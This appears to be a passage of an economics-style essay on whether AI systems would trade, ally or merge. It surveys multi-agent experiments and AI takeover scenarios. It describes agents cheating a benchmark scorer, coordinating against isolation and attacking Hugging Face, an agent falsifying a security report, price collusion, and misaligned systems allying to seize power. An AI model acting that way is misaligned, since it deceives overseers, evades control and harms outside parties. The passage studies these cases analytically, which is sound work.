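Both groups of economists expect communication to become cheaper, but they disagree about whether the limits on large organisations will remain. Klein and Wieczorek think that complexity and scattered knowledge will keep large organisations slow, while cheaper checking makes outside suppliers easier to use. Hadfield and Koh, and Imas and colleagues, attribute the limits largely to people's slow communication, unspoken knowledge and private aims, problems that AI systems may not have. In the cost curves, the first view implies a small saving on integration, such as 2, and the second implies a large one, such as 7.

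For A and B, the size of the saving depends on the kind of integration. Under common control, B still has its own goal, so A can't assume B's reports are true, even if they are complete and free to send. A must therefore keep supervising B. Free messages would then save little, and the two systems might integrate less often than before.

Inside C, no part has a reason to mislead another, so free messages are more useful there. But in the earlier example, ending supervision had already reduced H to 4 + 0.5k and made the merger the lowest-cost choice when k was above 0.8. If free messages save 2 units for both trade and the merger, the costs become 3k and 2 + 0.5k, and the boundary stays at 0.8. If they save 2 units for trade and 3 for the merger, the boundary falls to 0.4. On these figures, a shared goal changes the decision much more than cheap communication does.

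An experiment could compare the two views by giving the same job to a group of copies and a group of independent AI suppliers. In Imas and colleagues' model, it matters whether the hundredth copy raises the output of the others or slows them down. Klein and Wieczorek predict that adding the hundredth supplier will cost about as much as adding the tenth. The suppliers would need real opportunities to profit from cheating. Otherwise, the experiment would miss the cost of cheating, which free messages are least likely to remove.

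## What experiments and incidents with current AI agents show

Researchers have begun to measure some of these costs in AI agents, language models that can take actions as well as write text. Most of the studies are of groups of agents working together on one task for one user. Such a group is already integrated, so these studies are more relevant to the cost of running C than to trade between A and B. Other experiments pair agents that serve different people. In a July 2026 incident, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents organised themselves without permission.

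### One agent compared with several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). It tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each working alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the members never communicated, and the system joined their answers together. A centralised team had a coordinator that handed out work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the members all talked to each other. A hybrid team had a coordinator and some direct communication between members. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so the messages a team sent left it less computation for the task.

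The table shows a single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate for the worst and best kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent's success | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

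On average, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent, but results varied widely. In the Minecraft benchmark, where agents have to craft objects, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, putting the stones in place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one member to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although looking up the recipe took one step and every member could see the inventory. In the financial benchmark, one member could study regulation and news while others read company filings or assessed operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings.

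This fits Williamson's distinction between adjustments that each party can make alone and those that parties must coordinate. Dividing the work helped when each agent could do its part alone and hurt when every step depended on the one before. The harm cannot have come from opportunism, since the agents had no private aims.

Kim and colleagues estimate that a team needs between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) Independent teams had the lowest overhead and hybrid teams the highest. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks, a finding reflected in the title of the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026). But decentralised teams did better than a single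 agent in office work, where the single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and centralised teams did worse on command-line tasks, where it succeeded only 34 per cent of the time.

They also fitted a statistical model that picked the best arrangement in 87 per cent of the cases they had held back for testing. But the model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, and a version using only the agents' general ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36 per cent. So the study clearly shows that the task matters, but it doesn't establish which part of coordination causes the losses.

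In describing its research system, Anthropic argues that once agents are intelligent enough, groups of them can accomplish far more than individuals. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results if the group can use more tokens than a single agent. Each subordinate agent in Anthropic's system has its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, so the group can take in more than one agent could. A, which owns a data centre, might willingly use six times as many tokens to finish a job in a day instead of a week.

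*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a best team size of about eight agents for developing web applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell until teams reached that size, then rose. But total token use kept rising as teams grew. For example, if one agent would use 100 units and each member of a team of eight would use 40, the team would use 320 units on the same application. Eight is therefore the best size only if the larger team works faster or better. Applying Coase's rule would mean comparing that benefit with the team's total cost.

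### Failures without conflicting goals

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of agent teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The teams, built with seven software frameworks for running groups of agents, failed between 41 and 86.7 per cent of the time. These rates are probably out of date, because most of the runs used models from the GPT-4 family or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also do not show how many failures teamwork caused, since a single agent might have failed many of the same tasks.

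The causes of these failures are more informative than the failure rates. Agents often repeated steps they had already completed, ignored task requirements or did not notice that they had finished. In one case, a supervisor agent kept trying to log in with a wrongly formatted username. The agent that ran the phone application knew the right format but did not mention it, and the supervisor never asked, although neither agent had anything to gain from the failure.

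In another framework, which simulates a software company, the "chief product officer" agent sometimes ended a discussion before the "chief executive" agent had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4 per cent rise in the success rate. So it can matter who has the right to decide even when no agent has a private interest in the decision.

Dai and Shah concluded that differences in aims cause most of the cost of coordinating people. In these teams, much of the cost remained even though members had the same task. Shah's original worry about explaining complicated plans therefore seems justified for 2025's agents, though the costs may fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many groups of agents rely on elaborate prompts, and predicts that developers will train agents for teamwork instead.

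### Contextual transaction cost

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, proposes measuring this kind of loss as *contextual transaction cost*, the cost of making what one agent knows about a task usable by another agent, a tool or a person. For each event in a run, Liu adds up six weighted burdens: tokens and delay, the handoff, detail lost in summaries, drift in meaning, checking, and oversight. The measure is narrower than an ordinary transaction cost because it does not cover finding a partner, bargaining or guarding against deceit.

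Liu has tested the measure, but so far the tests are weak. The main one is a simulation of 8,000 invented tasks, each done by seven kinds of organisation. Efficiency was 91 per cent lower in the quarter of cases with the highest contextual cost than in the quarter with the lowest. However, Liu defines efficiency as

quality × probability of success ÷ (1 + λ × cost)

where λ sets how heavily cost counts, and the cost already includes contextual transaction cost. Suppose two groups are certain to succeed and both produce work of quality 90. If λ × cost is 0.1 for one and 1 for the other, their efficiencies are about 82 and 45. The second group looks far worse even though its work is just as good.

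The same problem affects the tests with real models. Liu ran each of four arrangements 12 times on small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Single agents scored 92 for quality and 81 for efficiency, while groups that shared a memory scored 94 and 45. The groups did slightly better work, so their lower efficiency came from the deduction for cost. With weaker open models, every kind of group did better work than a single agent, but Liu ran each arrangement only eight times.

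A more convincing test would be to fix the six weights in advance and check whether the measure predicts something it doesn't include, such as the number of errors in the finished work.

### Agents that serve different people

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents in a position closer to that of A and B. Each agent acted for a different *principal* (the person or organisation it represents), had its own files, passwords and instructions, and could communicate with the other agents only by sending messages. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios with models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. The principals wanted the same thing in some scenarios and were opponents in others, such as auctions and contract negotiations.

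The agents could consult a directory and send messages instantly, so search costs should have been close to zero. But easy communication only helps an agent that thinks to search, and the agents often contacted nobody unless their instructions said that another agent held a missing document. In a legal scenario, an agent reported that it had not received an expert's report, but it had never asked for the report, which another agent in the directory had.

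The agents were also poor at monitoring. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim. Some agents noticed a contradiction but did not use it. A merchant told one shopping agent that an item would be back in stock in 18 days. The agent noticed that the warehouse's list showed units available, but it still gave up the purchase. Monitoring this weak would do little to deter an opportunistic B.

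Bargaining produced many agreements but wasted some of the possible gains. In 73 of 175 valid contracts, different terms would have made at least one side better off and neither worse off. Negotiators also revealed the worst price they would accept, which makes a deal easier to reach but can leave the negotiator with little of the gain. In the earlier example, A would give up to 8,000 machine hours for a program that B would sell for as few as 6,000. If A reveals its limit, B can ask for 7,999 and keep almost the whole gain.

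Bargaining skill may also vary considerably between agents. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Deng and colleagues (2024) in which language models bargained much as game theory predicts, and another by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which some agents got much better deals than others. In the hold-up game, such a difference could determine whether B invests.

Automatic rules sometimes compensated for the agents' poor checking. A sealed-bid auction that always chose the highest authorised bid gave deceptive bidders no advantage. But a rule also has to cover conflicting evidence. An agent holding a buyer's payment in escrow received tracking numbers that did not match and kept the money indefinitely instead of returning it. System D, the trusted third party in the earlier example, could fail A and B in the same way without taking a bribe.

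Some agents acted deceitfully when their principals asked them to. In a security scenario, an agent had private instructions to hide which computer had carried out an attack. It received proof of the true source but still named a false one in its official report. This shows that current agents can act opportunistically on someone else's behalf, but not that they would do so for goals of their own.

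Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on AI agents to label the records, and they designed the scenarios to reveal kinds of failure, not to estimate how common each kind is. They also did not set out to study hold-up. Missing documents and careless checking raise transaction costs, but they don't show whether an agent would refuse to invest because it expected its partner to exploit it.

### Price collusion and promises

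Collusion between AI systems could be evidence that they can sustain relational contracts, as cartels do. Hadfield and Koh survey experiments in which independent pricing algorithms, some of them using language models, kept prices above the competitive level when they set prices repeatedly. They also report similar evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing began there in 2017.

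Algorithms may charge high prices without having anything like an agreement. Hadfield and Koh cite Abada and Lambin (2023), who suggest that algorithms may collude because they do not try enough alternatives. When the researchers forced them to explore more, prices moved towards the competitive level. In another study, by Dou and colleagues (2024), bad luck could teach a trading algorithm to stop trading aggressively, even though aggressive trading might have been profitable later. Two such algorithms would not compete with each other because neither had learned that it could gain by competing. A more capable A would probably realise that it could gain, and would then hold back only if it expected B to punish it for competing.

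Shekkizhar and colleagues found no collusion in their markets unless the instructions invited it. When invited, some models colluded in almost every market and others consistently refused. The older experiments may have had a different result because their algorithms had many rounds in which to learn from each other. The differences between models are a problem for the economic theory, because when two models face the same payoffs and only one colludes, their training explains the difference better than their incentives do. A and B would need to know what kind of system they were dealing with as well as what that system stood to gain.

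### The Hugging Face incident

Researchers arranged the groups in these experiments, but in July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents formed a group that OpenAI had tried to prevent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

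OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some that had impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, discovered other agents, and created an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

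Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, a request for help, more than 50 agents had joined the group and sent over a thousand messages. Agents began to specialise, some as coordinators or recruiters. The agents developed conventions such as "hold", "veto" and "stop" to avoid interfering with each other's work, but these did not always prevent conflict.

METR thinks the group reached several milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long they ran. But the group was looking for a general way to fool the scorer and did not find one during the period METR studied. METR also finds it hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted the agents. One coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

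Much of that effort also went into dealing with a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented. The agents worked out early how to produce answers the scorer would accept, but they believed it would also check how they had obtained them. They could apparently have cheated successfully from the start. A thousand agents can share a mistaken belief, just as three identical reviewers can approve the same faulty program.

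### Trade, common control or shared purpose

Some of the activity on the board resembled trade. Agents asked each other for information, and agents with identical tasks sometimes formed teams. But they also posted their findings for everyone to use, without waiting for anything in exchange. Some even volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, which a trader would normally do only in return for something.

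There were also signs of common control. One coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator, often through other agents. But the coordinator's authority seems to have depended on the others' willingness to accept its assignments. If it could not deny an agent access to something the agent needed, it had no control rights in Hart and Moore's sense. METR notes that the agents may have mistaken these assignments for legitimate instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in some cases, which may explain much of their obedience.

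Shared purpose explains more of what happened. The agents with impossible tasks all wanted a way to fool the scorer, and one agent's use of such a method left no less for the others. But a common interest alone does not explain why agents took risks for the group. Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of passing its own task, and by giving up that chance it can raise the chances of 700 others by one percentage point each. On average, the group would gain seven passes and lose 0.2. An agent that cares only about its own result would still refuse and let another agent volunteer.

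Recruiters looked for agents with little to lose, such as those that had almost used up their budget or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. These agents sacrificed less by helping, but that did not give them a selfish reason to help. METR reports that agents joined the attack because they thought the research would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board soon took part.

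This was more like a loose alliance of systems with similar goals and a disposition to help each other than a goal merger, because the agents did not build a successor or give up their own tasks. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so nearly all had the same training. We cannot tell from this how a system would treat an unfamiliar system with a different goal.

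Another weakness of METR's account is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, which were too long for people to read in full. They warn that it made mistakes, may have described the agents' behaviour too charitably, and could have deliberately misled them. METR's count of the messages is therefore more reliable than its explanation of why the agents sent them.

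Identical models don't always share a purpose either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which several copies of Claude interact in shared environments. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about these experiments, describes one in which three identical copies received contradictory tasks involving the same computer. As the title indicates, the agents' truce did not bring their users success. If C assigned conflicting targets to its copies, it could create the same kind of conflict within itself.

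### Agents that could not choose

This evidence is limited mainly because most of these agents never chose between trade and integration. Kim and colleagues assigned each model to a team or made it work alone. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave each agent a principal, a role and a set of passwords. The agents at OpenAI did choose to cooperate, but they could not have hired, bought or merged with each other in any lasting way. They had no data centres or money of their own, and many of their runs ended at about the same time on 12 July.

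Without lasting assets, an agent has little to invest in a partner and little to lose by cheating one. If it also keeps no memory between runs, it cannot build a reputation or value future business. An agent that cannot combine its goal with another's cannot show whether it would prefer a goal merger. Most of the agents in each incident or team came from a single developer, so they may have cooperated more easily than A and B would.

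Under these conditions, the studies give a rough idea of how much current agents lose when they divide a task and pass on information, and of how badly they search for partners and check claims. They provide much less evidence about asset specificity, the effect of ownership on investment, or what one system would accept in return for handing control to another.

An experiment could give that choice to two agents from different developers. Each would have its own goals, a budget that carried over between rounds, and a memory of how the other had treated it. The researchers could run the earlier hold-up game, vary what B's program would be worth elsewhere, and let the agents sign a long-term contract, sell control of an asset, or adopt a common goal, each at a stated cost. If the agents chose closer arrangements as the program's outside value fell, asset specificity would matter in the way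 Williamson expected.

The agents might also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Hadfield and Koh point out that language models learn from economics textbooks and articles. An agent that recognised the hold-up game might refuse to invest because it had read that a rational player should. The researchers would therefore have to present the same incentives in an unfamiliar task, where an agent that failed to protect its investment would lose something it was really trying to get.

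## Applying the theory to scenarios with misaligned AI

No experiment has yet given AI agents a real choice between trade and integration, so any forecast must rest mainly on theory. The theory is easiest to apply as a series of questions, because the answer to an early question can make later ones unnecessary.

1. *Are the two systems close enough in strength to bargain?* If one would gain more by seizing the other than by trading with it, absorption is likely and the cost curves don't apply.
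2. *How specific are their investments?* A rough measure is how long each would need to replace the other, and how much it would lose in the meantime. If the answer is "very little", they will probably trade.
3. *Can they enforce a long-term agreement?* If so, an alliance can protect investments that are too specific for ordinary trade.
4. *Can each check a merged system before handing over its assets?* If not, a goal merger is very risky, and they can integrate only if one accepts the other's control.
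5. *What would integration cost?* This includes supervising a partner that keeps its own goals, or designing, negotiating and checking a successor.

### Three cases on the cost curves

In the earlier example, the cost was 2 + 3k for trade, 5 + 1.5k for a hybrid and 10 + 0.5k for integration, where k is asset specificity. The table applies these formulas to three cases, with invented values of k.

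| Case | k | Trade | Hybrid | Integration | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many agents selling standard services | 1 | 5 | 6.5 | 10.5 | Trade |
| Two developers' systems that partly depend on each other | 4 | 14 | 11 | 12 | Hybrid |
| One system running on another's hardware | 7 | 23 | 15.5 | 13.5 | Integration |

An agent that buys translation or machine time can change suppliers as soon as one cheats, so the suppliers' ultimate goals hardly matter. If a goal merger had a fixed cost of only 4, as in the illustration of Dai's argument, its total cost here would be 4.5, slightly less than that of trade. But the fixed cost of 4 assumed a long relationship, which a buyer of standard services has little reason to expect.

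Where B runs on A's hardware, integration costs least and would probably mean common control by A. However, A can already lock B out and may be able to copy it, so B might have nothing to bargain with. If B has no copy elsewhere and no skill that A would struggle to extract, absorption is more likely than an agreement. If B has some protection, integration by agreement costs less than a long contract as long as the fixed cost of supervising B is below 12.

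The forecast for the two developers' systems is the most sensitive to the assumptions. Suppose the systems are about equally strong and neither will accept the other's control, so integration would have to be a goal merger. The merger's fixed cost is 10 here instead of 4 because the systems have different designs and would need to check their successor thoroughly. The next table changes two of the conditions.

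| Conditions at k = 4 | Trade | Hybrid | Integration | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can enforce long contracts and check a merged system | 14 | 11 | 12 | Hybrid |
| They can check a merged system but not enforce long contracts | 14 | 17 | 12 | Integration |
| They can do neither | 14 | 17 | 22 | Trade |

Without enforcement, the slope of the hybrid's cost rises from 1.5 to 3, the same as for trade. A hybrid then costs 3 units more than trade at every level of specificity, so it has no advantage, and the two systems merge. If they also cannot check the successor, the fixed cost of merging rises to 20 and they trade instead. A forecast based only on the absence of courts could therefore wrongly predict a merger.

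Without enforceable contracts, trade becomes cheaper than merging once the fixed cost of merging exceeds 12. At a fixed cost of 4, merging would cost 6 in total, and the systems would prefer it to an alliance even if contracts were perfectly enforced. Nobody has measured what it would cost to build and check a merged system, so the forecast for this case is very uncertain.

The two systems could also switch to portable programs, as A and B did in the earlier example. If trade, at a cost of 14, is their best option, they would give up as much as 9 units of performance to reduce k to 1, where trade costs 5. Systems that can neither ally nor merge may therefore come to depend little on each other.

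### A treaty system designed by rivals

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, includes something very close to a goal merger. In one of its endings, the leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned but have different goals. They propose that their governments replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is officially meant to serve both nations, but it pursues a compromise between the two systems' goals and eventually kills nearly everyone.

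Each side installs Consensus-1 gradually on its own machines, which gives both some protection against betrayal. Suppose each side has 100 machines and one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30 per cent complete. It would have 70 machines under its old system, against the 30 running Consensus-1 in its own data centres and the other side's 100.

This protection is much weaker if the sides are unequal. If one starts with 70 machines and the other with 10, the stronger side would still have 49 against 31 at the same stage. Counting only machines, it would have the advantage if it broke the agreement at any point before the replacement was about 43 per cent complete. The parties therefore still need to be close in strength, even if they can inspect the successor.

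A sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a different arrangement. A misaligned American system, Agent-4, expects its developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The leading Chinese system, also misaligned, cooperates with the copy. The scenario compares the result to a "corporate merger" because hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems work together throughout the Chinese company. The two systems keep their own goals, so this is an alliance in the terms used here.

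According to the AI Futures Project, each system would do best to cooperate while that was useful, then betray the other once it was able to seize power alone. The alliance survives because neither system ever gains that ability.

Hold-up theory suggests that this alliance would be less secure at first. Agent-4 depends on hardware that the Chinese system largely controls, and it soon gives away its research insights, which are its main asset. Within weeks the Chinese system is nearly as capable, and the company freezes Agent-4's copies. The Chinese system could then demand much better terms or end the alliance. The Chinese system's continued loyalty is easier to understand later, when Agent-4 has spread to other countries and gained influence over their weapons.

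The two then negotiate with Elara-3, an American system that serves the United States and its allies. Mutual dependence can't protect this agreement, because Elara-3 might soon become far stronger than the others. They agree that the Chinese system will get half of outer space, while Agent-4 and Elara-3 get a quarter each. They design another Consensus-1 to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and this secret division. Here the three systems survive and keep separate goals, so Consensus-1 serves as an arbiter.

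The arrangement is extremely expensive to set up. Governments first shut down about 90 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI, and factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. Even then, the three systems are not entirely sure that they have given it the right goals.

The scenario illustrates such a deal but does not show that one is likely. Its main writer tried endings without Consensus-1 and ran into problems, but could not tell whether the problems reflected the real world or his own lack of imagination. He also let the deal hold partly because that outcome was easier to model. Kokotajlo commented that the events seemed a bit too fast and too optimistic.

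### A market of AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which misaligned systems would have less opportunity to merge. Very capable AI would provide services, such as translating, designing machines or developing new services. Some of these products would be agents, but progress would not depend on any agent with broad goals of its own. Drexler argues that a collection of services is not equivalent to a single system that maximises one utility function, and that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling advantage over such a collection. On the cost curves, his proposal resembles the market for standard services at k = 1, with people as the customers.

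Drexler also argues that collusion is fragile and that people can readily prevent it, even among superintelligent systems. The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026 are evidence that preventing it isn't always easy. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, and Drexler acknowledges that some conditions favour collusion more than others. Services from many developers might organise less easily.

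*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post that followed several months of conversations with Drexler, calls his ideas important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions. One reason for doubt is that a service may not stay standard. A design service that has spent years learning how one factory works may be very hard to replace, which would raise k.

There may also be a market for agents even if services can do all the useful work. Someone who simply wants more money might pay a lot for an agent that could earn it unsupervised and by any available means. Drexler warns that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build and calls for more research on how to avoid agent-like behaviour.

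His later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and proposes that people direct it through structured workflows. That proposal is about what to build, so the theory of trade and integration is still relevant wherever people build systems with their own goals, by design or by accident.

### One AI or many

In a December 2025 talk, AI researcher Beren Millidge considered a future with one dominant system, which he calls "AI monotheism", and one with many competing systems, which he calls "AI polytheism". He expects diminishing returns to intelligence to make it harder for one system to pull far ahead. A leader also has to be stronger than all its rivals combined, because they can unite against it.

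Suppose the leader has a strength of 40 and five rivals have 12 each. The leader could defeat any one of them, but together they have 60. If one rival joins the leader, the balance becomes 52 to 48 in the leader's favor, and each of the other four may hurry to join while it can still get good terms. The rivals' coalition could last a long time if each expected the others to stay, or collapse almost at once if each expected somebody to leave.

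Millidge also describes how many systems might become one. Like Dai, he thinks AI systems might avoid the coordination costs that limited human empires, either by sending out copies of themselves or by merging. He thinks a single system would be very hard to undo once it formed, so the chance of ending up with one may grow with time. But he expects systems to join a larger mind only if it offers them something they value. A voluntary merger would therefore have to reflect its members' goals to some extent, whereas a system that conquered its rivals could ignore their goals.

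Even a mind whose parts agreed would be limited by how fast signals could travel between them. Millidge gives the example of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure built around a star to collect its energy. If a sphere several light-minutes across had to think as a whole, it could complete only about one thought every few minutes. Colonies around other stars would have to act on their own for years and might develop different goals. He compares parts that start reproducing for their own benefit to cancer.

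He suggests that minds might instead behave like slime moulds, whose cells come together for a while and then separate. This would avoid the permanence of a goal merger, but the setup costs would recur with each new merger. In the earlier example, designing and checking the merged system cost 240 units, or 4 a month. If the system lasted only six months, that would rise to 40 a month. The members would also have to trust the merged system to dissolve itself and return their assets.

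### Law and human correction

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that if AI systems can merge, they would not need the laws Hanson wanted people to rely on, so working to preserve legal institutions for this purpose would probably be futile. He added that even if many people survived as comfortable "retirees", humanity would probably lose most of what it could have achieved in the universe.

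A commenter hesitated to accept this because most technologies have not disrupted centuries-long trends in how people resolve conflicts. The commenter expected AI to make cooperation easier, but only gradually. If the ability to merge improves gradually, people may notice the danger while they can still respond. But responding would require them to give up the benefits of better coordination, which may be difficult when each improvement looks harmless.

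The cost curves also suggest that AI systems would still have some use for law even with low merging costs. In the earlier example, some trade in standard goods continued until the fixed cost of integration fell to 2, and systems that trade need rules about property. Those rules need not protect people, so Hanson's proposal also requires that people keep some power to enforce the law or have something the systems want.

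Dai's second conclusion is that *corrigible* systems, which let people shut them down or change how they work, may be unable to merge with systems that aren't corrigible. Even two corrigible systems would have trouble merging if they answered to different people. Dai concluded that an approach to AI safety that aims to keep systems competitive must also preserve their ability to coordinate with other AI systems.

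However, corrigible systems can use human courts, an advantage that misaligned ones may lack. At k = 4, two corrigible systems with an enforceable contract could form an alliance at a cost of 11, while two misaligned systems that could not enforce contracts would have to merge at a cost of 12. The misaligned pair would have the lower cost only if the fixed cost of merging fell below 9. If the fixed cost fell to 4, their total cost would be 6, and Dai's concern about competitiveness would be serious.

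The people in charge of two corrigible systems could also combine their authority. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two American companies merge and choose one of their AI systems as the flagship. Developers could similarly agree on a joint procedure for correcting a merged system, so that both original systems would be open to correction in the same way. Such agreements would take people a long time to negotiate and would not help a corrigible system merge with a misaligned one.

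Corrigibility may make trade harder too. A can't fully rely on B's promise if B's developer can change B's goals later. The developer could partly solve this problem by becoming a party to the contract and accepting liability if a change to B causes a breach. It could still keep its power to shut B down.

### What human institutions can change

People can influence most of the conditions in the five questions, though some measures would have mixed effects. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out that the same participants and incentives can often support several stable arrangements, some much better than others. They want researchers to treat institutions as part of the design of AI from the start. They also note that developers can change an AI system within days, while laws and social norms may take months or years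 to change. A government that waits until powerful systems are merging may therefore act too late.

Preventing any one AI system from gaining a large lead makes it less likely to absorb the others and more likely to bargain with them. Rodriguez and Cox describe one such proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the *AI 2027* team. In it, the United States and China make a verified agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, with a cautious decade in which to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would have several companies in several countries advance slowly. Slower growth would also reduce the sudden changes in strength that make promises hard to keep. But if several of the systems were misaligned, each would have more partners of similar strength with which to ally or merge.

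*Asset specificity.* Governments and large customers can require common formats and programs that run on many kinds of chip. If this reduced k from 4 to 1.5 for the two developers' systems, trade would cost 6.5, a hybrid 7.25 and integration 10.75. The systems would then have little reason to form even an alliance. Systems that hide from people could still use private formats.

*Enforcement.* Courts that enforced some contracts between AI systems would lower the transaction costs of alliances and weaken the case for merging. The courts could refuse to enforce agreements that harm people, so only deals that the systems were willing to disclose would benefit. Trivedi and colleagues add that such coordination depends on legitimacy, because participants who stop accepting the rules will resist or evade them. Misaligned systems might accept the courts only while enforceable contracts benefited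 them more than evading the law.

Frequent retraining or replacement shortens the time misaligned systems can expect to deal with each other, which weakens their informal alliances and may help people. But a system that expects to disappear soon also has less reason to keep its promises to people, and more reason to merge or attack while it still can.

Better methods for reading an AI system's goals would help people find misaligned systems, but two misaligned systems could use the same methods to check the successor they would merge into. If this reduced the fixed cost of merging from 20 to 10 in the example without enforceable contracts, they would merge instead of trade. Stopping research on these methods would be a poor remedy, since people need them too and capable systems might develop them anyway.

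*The cost of building a successor.* People can raise this cost by controlling the hardware that a successor would need, without making AI systems harder to understand. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes international inspectors and tamper-resistant devices that show whether servers are training AI. These measures work in the scenario only because people invested in them beforehand. They would also have to cover secret deals between AI systems, since the scenario's governments help install a successor whose real purpose most of them do not know.

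Hardware controls could be less strict if AI systems could also make enforceable contracts. At k = 4, the controls would then only have to raise the fixed cost of merging above 9, rather than 12, to make a merger unattractive.
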